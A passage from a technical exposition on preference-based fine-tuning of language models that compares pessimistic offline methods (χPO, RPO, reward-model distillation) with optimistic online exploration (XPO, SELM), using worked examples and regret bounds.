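If the data cover every response and $V$ is below $V^*$, the last bracket is positive. The term then penalises responses that are more common under the policy than in the data.

The 2026 paper proposes to increase this effect by adding $\beta$ to every reward after subtracting the group average, which is the same as setting $V = \bar r - \beta$. It reports that this makes training more robust. In the three-response example, with A and B equally common, the plain average gives $V = 0.5$ and leaves C with a probability of 0.25. The shifted version gives $V = -0.5$, which is below the threshold of 0.21, so the loss is lowest when C has zero probability. A squared loss can thus treat missing responses pessimistically, but only if the baseline is low enough. DRO learns $V$ from the same incomplete data,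 and nothing keeps it below the threshold.

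## The case for pessimism when the dataset is fixed

In DPO and DRO, the probability of responses missing from the dataset depends on how the network generalises and where training starts. Advocates of pessimism want the training objective to determine these probabilities instead, and to disfavour responses for which there is little evidence.

The case for pessimism builds on a point Jin and colleagues made about offline reinforcement learning, that picking the highest estimate favours options with little data whose scores are high by chance. The problem is worse for a language model, which can produce so many responses that a search for the highest scores is very likely to find overestimates. Overestimates also do more harm than underestimates. Training makes an overestimated response common, and with a fixed dataset no new label corrects the error, whereas an underestimated response stays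 rare and the policy misses a possible improvement.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out this argument for preference data. They assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numerical features. For a language model, the features could come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed. Comparisons provide information only about differences between features, which the following matrix summarises:

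$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top, \qquad \Delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^1) - \phi(x_i,y_i^2).$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum likelihood estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter lies in the confidence set

$$\Theta = \Big\{\theta : \big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{1/2}(\theta - \hat\theta)\big\| \le w\Big\}, \qquad w = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

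Here $B$ bounds the size of $\theta$, $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The set is narrow in directions that judges have compared often and wide in the others. The pessimistic policy maximises the lowest value that any parameter in the set gives it:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v\big)\big].$$

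Subtracting the fixed vector $v$ removes the unknown constant offset in the rewards. The minimum equals the best-fit value minus an uncertainty penalty, $w\,\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v)\|$.

Its guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy, measured relative to $v$, and $\hat J$ its pessimistic value. The loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ has three parts:

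$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The third cannot be positive when the confidence set contains the truth, because $\hat J$ is then a lower bound. Only the first remains, and it concerns the best policy alone:

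$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2w\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\big\|.$$

The norm on the right is the coverage term. If it stays bounded, the loss shrinks with $\sqrt{d/n}$, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Under the best-fit rule, the third bracket can be positive because it measures how much the learned reward overestimates the value of the policy selected using it.

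An example with four responses to one prompt shows the difference. The true parameter is $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. Judges compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons and $y_2$ with $y_3$ in the remaining one. They never see $y_4$, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Best-fit reward if $y_2$ beats $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| $y_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
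| $y_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $y_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The worse response $y_2$ has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with $y_3$. When it does, the best fit makes the first parameter about as large as the bound on $\theta$ allows, which gives the last column when $n$ is large. The best-fit rule then picks $y_1$ and has a loss of 1. Its average loss is at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains, because the additional comparisons never involve $y_3$.

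The pessimistic rule gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ low values because both depend on a parameter that only one label provides information about. The reward of $y_4$ depends on the second parameter, which is also the difference in reward between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Judges have measured that difference $n-1$ times, so the rule has a reliable estimate of $y_4$'s reward even though $y_4$ never appears in the data. The coverage term stays close to 1, and the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

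The best-fit rule in this example has no KL penalty, so it is a weaker baseline than the greedy method, which has one. Suppose the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability, for an average reward of −0.45, and $\beta = 1$. If $y_2$ wins its comparison, the greedy policy's average reward is −0.74, which is worse than before training. If $y_3$ wins, it is −0.14. The penalty makes the failure less severe but does not prevent it. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a reason for regularisation that keeps a policy near its starting point, and they note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. Later researchers who argued for pessimism therefore had to show that the KL penalty is inadequate and find a substitute that can train a language model.

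### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of one in a million. The true reward is 0 for every response, but the learned reward is 1 for this response and 0 for all others. Moving all the probability to this response incurs a KL penalty of $\beta \log 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$, which is less than the apparent gain of 1 when $\beta$ is below 0.072. The closed-form solution gives the response a probability of 2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$.

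Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace this weakness to the logarithm. Their measure of coverage is the average ratio between a policy and the reference policy, which they assume produced the data:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward $\hat r$ on responses from the reference policy. Leaving aside the unknown shift in the rewards, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error on responses from $\pi$:

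$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\hat r - r^*\big|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

In the one-in-a-million case, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the reward model looks excellent. A policy that always gives the overrated response has $C^\pi = 10^6$, so the bound is 1, which equals the true error. The KL divergence of the same policy is only 13.8, because the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio. A penalty that tracks uncertainty has to grow with the ratio itself.

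A large enough $\beta$ can still limit the effect of a bounded error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection disappears for some unbounded rewards. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. The result applies when $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability that $U$ exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

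The proof builds a policy that raises the total probability of responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. These responses add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward, because each is worth at least $t$. For large $t$ the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(U>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence tends to zero as $t$ rises. For $c = 10$ and a tail of $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$, the divergence is 0.02 at $t = 10^4$ and 0.0003 at $t = 10^6$. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, it is near 10 at both thresholds. Since $c$ can be any number, some policies with a heavy tail have arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no KL divergence, whatever the value of $\beta$.

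If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is very small. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses become no better than the starting model's. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem covers language models because each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

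The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but the evidence that it describes current reward models is weak. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy used the best sequence from that search 1% of the time, it would incur more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Training might also never reach the harmful policies, and a bounded reward rules them out.

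Kwa and colleagues also show that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely when quality has no upper limit and error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Overoptimisation still occurs in practice, which they attribute to dependence between error and quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues replace most of the KL penalty's work with a penalty on $C^\pi$ itself. The χ² divergence is $D_{\chi^2} = (C^\pi - 1)/2$, and the new objective is

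$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term cancels in a comparison, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in DPO. The loss of χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) is therefore the DPO loss with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$:

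$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l)\Big).$$

The full method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a range set by the largest possible reward. It keeps the logarithm because, under the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the equation for the reward then fails. Since $\log z$ falls to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero, the logarithm keeps every probability positive. Any positive weight on the logarithm up to 1 yields the same guarantee.

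For large $z$ the new term dominates, so a response's probability grows roughly linearly with its reward divided by $\beta$ rather than exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio $z$ is at most of order $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. In the one-in-a-million case with $\beta = 0.05$, χPO gives the overrated response about 18 times its reference probability, or 0.002%. The χ² penalty also rules out the heavy-tail construction whenever the learned reward has finite variance, because the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}$.

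With constants omitted, the guarantee for χPO holds against every comparison policy $\pi^*$ and has three terms:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \beta\,C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward without any penalty, and $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks with $1/n$. The bound does not depend on the coverage of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. The learned reward may overrate $\hat\pi$ by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, but the objective also subtracts a multiple of $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$. The difference $\varepsilon\sqrt{c} - \beta c$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for every $c$. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's guarantees need global coverage.

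Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap with four responses. A safe response has a reward of 1/2 and makes up half of what the reference policy produces. A poor response with a reward of 0 makes up nearly all the rest. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With $n$ comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit equally well, and the one chosen may favour the rare response with a reward of 0. The table shows this case for $n = 1{,}000$.

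| Method | β | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Reward lost against always giving the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.032 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.145 | 94.0% | 3.0% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.032 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.004 |

DPO fails badly when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, here 0.072. A larger $\beta$ prevents this failure in the simple example, so the example alone does not show that the KL penalty is inadequate. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every $\beta$. In their summarisation experiments, χPO's lead over DPO was within the noise at standard settings and grew with longer training or a smaller $\beta$.

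The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from the data. If $\beta$ is set without regard to coverage, the guarantee's rate scales with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. The rate also omits constants that grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, as in other analyses of the Bradley-Terry model.

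The result also depends on that model. If preferences can be circular, a natural target is the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any rival. Huang and colleagues prove that a dataset that covers this policy well is not enough. They construct two preference models that no offline method can reliably tell apart, so every method's error stays above a fixed level on at least one of them, however large the dataset. A method also needs data on the target's potential rivals.

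### From a max-min problem to a supervised loss

A different approach keeps the KL penalty and makes the reward itself pessimistic. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the hard boundary of a confidence set with a trade-off. An imagined adversary may choose any reward function, but it pays for choosing one that fits the comparisons badly. If $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the data, the problem is

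$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ removes the unknown level of the rewards, as the vector $v$ does in the method of Zhu and colleagues.

The problem looks difficult because it requires a separate adversarial reward for every policy. It becomes simple if the maximum and minimum can trade places. With the reward fixed, the best policy is $\pi_r$ from the closed form, and the value of the KL-regularised objective is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. What remains is a minimisation over rewards:

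$$\min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] + \mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Substituting DPO's expression for the reward in terms of the policy cancels $Z_r$ and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y' \mid x)$ plus a constant. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, here averaged over the data, and the whole problem reduces to

$$\min_\pi \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y' \mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

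The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating sample answers. Developers had already added such a term to preference training, and the derivation lets us interpret it as protection against an adversarial reward. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the winning responses as the baseline. Offline VPO has a related term, which comes from its calibration policy.

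The choice of baseline strongly affects the probability of responses missing from the dataset. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, A beats B in 75% of comparisons, C is absent, and DPO does not determine C's probability. If the baseline is the distribution of winning responses, 75% A and 25% B, the imitation term is lowest when the policy matches it, so C gets zero probability for any positive $\eta$. If the baseline is the reference policy and $\eta$ is small, the probabilities of A, B and C are close to 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so C stays near its original probability.

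Liu and colleagues prove that the max-min policy falls short of any policy that the $N$ comparisons cover by at most the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$, when both $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink at that rate. The guarantee extends to RPO only if the maximum and minimum can be exchanged, which is true when the family of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues consider convexity unrealistic for language models and prove that, without it, DPO with an imitation term can fail in the same way as plain DPO.

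Their four-response example shows the problem. The reward family contains two functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different rare response. In the original max-min problem, an adversary can reduce the reward of either rare response to 0, so the policy chooses the safe response. After the max and min are exchanged, the method must return the best policy for one of the two rewards. When $\beta$ is small, each of these policies favors a rare response, and the imitation term does not distinguish between them because neither rare response is in the data. If the family also contained the average of the two functions, both rare responses would have a reward of 1/2 under it, no more than the safe one, and the policy would no longer favor a rare response.

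RPO needs only one extra setting and no separate reward model. On 150 test prompts, it beat DPO 56% of the time with one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% with another, but the sampling error is about 4 percentage points.

### Distilling a family of reward models

Fitting a separate reward model first makes it possible to regularise and inspect the reward before it affects the policy. Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that its implicit reward matches the explicit one. For any two responses to the same prompt, labelled or not, the distillation loss is

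$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The targets are finite, so the policy has no incentive to drive a losing response to zero probability, as DPO does when each pair has a single label. A single reward model may still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues define a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible ones and maximise the worst-case improvement over the reference policy:

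$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{S}} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

For a single reward the largest attainable improvement is $\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$, which equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The pessimistic choice is therefore the reward whose best policy lies closest to the reference policy. The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it averages over responses from the reference policy and grows without limit if the new policy abandons any of them. In training, the constraint becomes a penalty of strength $\gamma$:

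$$\min_\pi \Big\{\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

The policy needs to match only one member of the family, and the second term pushes it towards a pessimistic one. Even with a single reward model, the penalty makes the method pessimistic over all rewards that approximately agree with that model. Adding the same penalty to DPO gives RPO with the reference policy as its baseline and $\gamma = \eta\beta$. This argument also swaps a maximum and a minimum, and Huang and colleagues include the approach in their objection about convexity.

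The reward models in the family determine what the method protects against. In one experiment, Fisch and colleagues made summary length a misleading sign of quality and trained five reward models on subsets that differed in how often the longer summary was preferred. They report better results than DPO when the preference data were biased and similar results when they were not. The extra work is training the reward models and scoring the data once, before policy training begins. If the family is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but if it is too large, it will include some reward that penalises almost any change, and the policy will stay close to where it started.

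### What pessimism gives up

All of these methods sacrifice improvement when the best-fit reward is right. Suppose a response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output and has a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. A large dataset would contain this response often enough to establish its reward accurately. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-regularised policy gives it nearly all the probability, while χPO gives it about 18%. Raising χPO's figure to 90% requires lowering $\beta$ to about 0.01. The $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ term in the guarantee represents this lost improvement, which is largest when the best policy is far from the reference policy.

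RPO with winning responses as its baseline has a different drawback. It pulls the policy towards answers already in the data, which works against the useful generalisation to unseen responses that Song and colleagues found. A small $\eta$ weakens this pull in a network that shares parameters, but it also weakens the protection RPO provides.

Pessimism improves the average result more when fewer of the high-scoring unseen responses are good. In the example with two rare responses, suppose the fit is equally likely to favour either one. At $\beta = 0.032$, DPO then gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. χPO also averages 0.5, so pessimism removes the risk without improving the average. If there were ten rare responses and only one were good, DPO would average about 0.1 and χPO would still average about 0.5. Pessimism also does better on average in the example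 from Zhu and colleagues, because the best-fit rule gains nothing from the lucky label that misleads it.

Most possible strings of text are poor answers, which supports the pessimistic view. However, the responses that matter are generally better than arbitrary text, because a supervised model must already give them some probability. A learned reward that generalises well will also rank many unseen responses correctly. The theorems protect against the worst reward function consistent with the data, but they do not show how often one that bad arises in training.

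## The case for optimism when new feedback can be collected

Online training soon corrects the estimated reward of an overrated response, because the policy gives the response often and judges compare it with others. The policy rarely gives an underrated response, so judges rarely see it and its estimate stays low. Advocates of optimism therefore want to collect labels for responses whose reward is uncertain and could be high.

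Most online methods rely on the randomness of sampling to find new responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and argue that it wastes an opportunity. Checking a proof or a program is often easier than writing one, so feedback could in principle teach a model to produce answers that its judges could not have written. But the model has to generate such an answer before anyone can reward it.

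### When passive sampling fails

Xie and colleagues prove that passive sampling can take a very long time, using an example with two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 1/2. The reference policy gives A with a tiny probability, $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and otherwise gives B. Moving all the probability to A adds a KL penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$ but raises the expected reward by almost 1/2, so the best policy nearly always gives A.

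Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy in each round, collects a label and refits the policy to all the labels so far. In the first round, both responses are B with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Comparing B with itself provides no information, because the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. The reference policy therefore still minimises the loss, and the next round can start from it again. The chance that the first $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds all compare B with itself is about 37%.

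| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds that can pass without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000000001 | 36 billion |

The number of rounds is exponential in $1/\beta$ only because the example makes A rarer as $\beta$ falls. For a given reference policy, it takes about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds to sample A, regardless of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ matters because it makes very rare responses worth finding, and passive sampling does not find them. The proof also relies on an unfavourable assumption that training returns the reference policy when every comparison is of B with itself, although many other policies minimise the loss equally well.

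### Replacing confidence bounds with a reward bias

The textbook remedy is to add an upper confidence bound to each estimated reward. In each round, the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) fits a reward by maximum likelihood, adds a bonus for uncertainty and computes the best policy for the sum. This bonus is hard to calculate for a large neural network. *Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the options. A learner can search all the parameter settings that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, or sample from a probability distribution over settings, but both are hard to implement. Training an ensemble of networks and measuring their disagreement is feasible, but it takes a lot of compute and has no guarantee outside simple problems.

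An older idea from control theory avoids confidence bounds. In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker noticed that a controller that repeatedly fits a model by maximum likelihood and then acts on it can, in the long run, underestimate the best possible value but not overestimate it. This is because the fitted model eventually predicts the results of the controller's own actions correctly, so the value it predicts is one that some policy really achieves. As *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) explains, Kumar and Becker countered this bias by adding a term $\alpha(t)J(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood, where $J(\theta)$ is the best value attainable if the parameters $\theta$ are correct. The weight $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit, so the term keeps favouring high-value models among those that fit equally well. It grows more slowly than the amount of data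 $t$, so models that fit worse are eventually ruled out. The scheme reaches the best long-run average reward, according to *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), but this result does not establish how long that takes.

Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a single objective with a guarantee for a finite number of rounds. For preference data, let $V(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ be the attainable value under a reward function $r$, and let $L_t(r)$ be its total Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons collected before round $t$. To remove the unknown shift, set the average reward under some baseline policy to zero. The learner then chooses

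$$r_t = \arg\max_r \big\{\alpha V(r) - L_t(r)\big\}$$

and uses $\pi_t$, the best policy for $r_t$. This is the RPO objective with the sign of the value term reversed. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, it selects one that promises a high value.

### Why the bias limits regret

The regret in round $t$ splits into two parts:

$$V(r^*) - J(r^*,\pi_t) = \big[V(r^*) - V(r_t)\big] + \big[V(r_t) - J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

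Because $r_t$ maximises the objective, the first bracket is at most $(L_t(r^*) - L_t(r_t))/\alpha$. A wrong reward function can fit the data slightly better than the true one by luck, but only slightly. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_t(r^*) - L_t(r_t) \le C\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta} - c\,S_t,$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $C$ and $c$ are constants, and $S_t$ is the total squared error of $r_t$ on the earlier comparisons.

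The KL penalties cancel in the second bracket, leaving the average of $r_t - r^*$ over responses from $\pi_t$, which is how much the learner overrates the responses it is about to give. The proof assumes that errors on new responses are linked to errors on old ones. Under this assumption, the overestimates over all $T$ rounds add up to at most $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_t S_t + \frac{d}{2\mu}$ for every $\mu > 0$, up to smaller terms. Here $d$ measures how often new responses can expose errors in a reward function that fits all the old ones. It is roughly the number of features when the reward is linear in them.

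Setting $\mu = 2c/\alpha$ makes the terms in $S_t$ cancel when the two parts are added:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim \frac{C\,T}{\alpha}\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta} + \frac{\alpha d}{4c}.$$

With $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal{R}|T/\delta)/d}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(|\mathcal{R}|T/\delta)}$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. This result holds without any assumption about how well the reference policy covers good responses, because whenever the learner overrates a response, it tries that response and gets new labels that make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

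### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues apply this principle to language models with a one-line change to DPO. In RPO, penalising a high attainable value amounts to raising the log-probability of the baseline policy's responses, so favouring a high value means lowering it. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) uses the reference policy as the baseline. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, collects a label and solves

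$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)\Big\}.$$

Because the added term lowers the probability of ordinary answers, other responses must become more likely.

In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy gives B a probability of $e^{-37.5}$. After a first round that compares B with itself, this policy and the reference policy have the same DPO loss, but the added term is $37.5\alpha$ lower for the best policy. XPO therefore moves to the best policy in the second round instead of taking up to 134,000 rounds.

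Optimism about A can also be wrong. Suppose A's true reward is 1/2 lower than B's, and the learner chooses between the policy that favours A and the one that is best for the true rewards. On average, each comparison of A with B then adds about 0.12 more to the first policy's loss than to the second's, while the added term favours the first policy by $37.5\alpha$ in every round. The two effects balance when the fraction of rounds in which XPO tries A is about $306\alpha$, or 9% for $\alpha = 0.0003$. The theory sets $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so this fraction shrinks as the planned number of rounds, $T$, grows.

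The guarantee for the best policy found in $T$ rounds is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true rewards, $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all of these policies. In the two-response example it is at most 2, because a dataset with equal shares of A and B covers both responses. The reference policy's coverage ratio, by contrast, is about $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. XPO therefore depends on the data that exploration could produce instead of the data that the reference policy produces.

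Two conditions limit how far the theorem applies to real models. First, it assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but the added term makes the problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to solve as $\beta$ falls. Exploration also matters most when $\beta$ is small. Second, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be as large as the number of possible texts unless the candidate policies have a lot in common.

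The second response also has to come from a suitable source. In the earlier example, A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, judges prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and C is unseen. If A stays three times as likely as B, the average log-probability in XPO's added term is −1.19 when C has a probability of 1/3, −2.13 at 0.9 and −2.10 at 0.01. Minimising the term can therefore make C very common or almost eliminate it. Eliminating C counts as optimistic because the value is measured against the reference policy's average reward, which a terrible C lowers. Drawing the second response from the reference policy corrects the mistake, because C is then the second response in a third of the comparisons whatever the current policy does. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small $\beta$. They still drew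 both from it when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the experiment does not test the algorithm in the theorem.

### Self-Exploring Language Models

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) independently derived nearly the same term. The derivation starts by adding the highest reward of any response, $\alpha \max_y r(x,y)$, to the objective for fitting the reward, then measures this reward relative to the reference policy and includes the KL penalty. Substituting the closed form gives the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi]$, which is XPO's term with a different scale for $\alpha$.

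Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the gradient shows that the term lowers the log-probability of each response from the current policy with a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. This weight is largest for responses that have already lost probability compared with the reference policy, which are those with a low implicit reward. They conclude that the method explores more selectively than DPO, which can shift probability to unseen responses indiscriminately. But the weight depends on the model's own estimate of reward, so a good response with a mistakenly low implicit reward is pushed down as strongly as a bad one.

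The practical method, SELM, differs from XPO in its data and its reference policy. It splits a preference dataset into three parts and uses one in each iteration. The model writes a response to each prompt, a small AI ranker ranks it with the two responses in the dataset, and training uses the best and worst of the three. The trained model then becomes the reference policy for the next iteration. The added term lowers the probability of the model's latest response even when the ranker placed it first, so $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the DPO loss to outweigh that term. Resetting the reference policy also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model. Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound using the proof technique of Xie and colleagues, but the bound applies to a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than to the version they trained.

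*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) groups these methods and online VPO as DPO with an added exploration bonus. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) disputes that such bonuses produce real optimism.

### When one response almost always wins

XPO's guarantee is very weak when rewards differ widely, because it contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$. When the reward range $R_{\max}$ is 10, this factor is about 500 million. Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on the range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it comes partly from the choice of opponent.

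Suppose one response has a reward 8 higher than a typical reference answer and another has a reward 10 higher. The first loses to the reference answer once in about 3,000 comparisons and the second once in about 22,000. Judges would need thousands of labels to tell the two apart this way, but would prefer the second 88% of the time if they compared them directly. A small difference in reward changes the chance of winning by that difference times $\sigma'(z)$, where $z$ is the lead over the opponent, and $\sigma'(z)$ shrinks like $e^{-z}$. XPO draws the second response in each comparison from the reference policy, so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. Large leads are common in tasks such as questions with a single correct answer.

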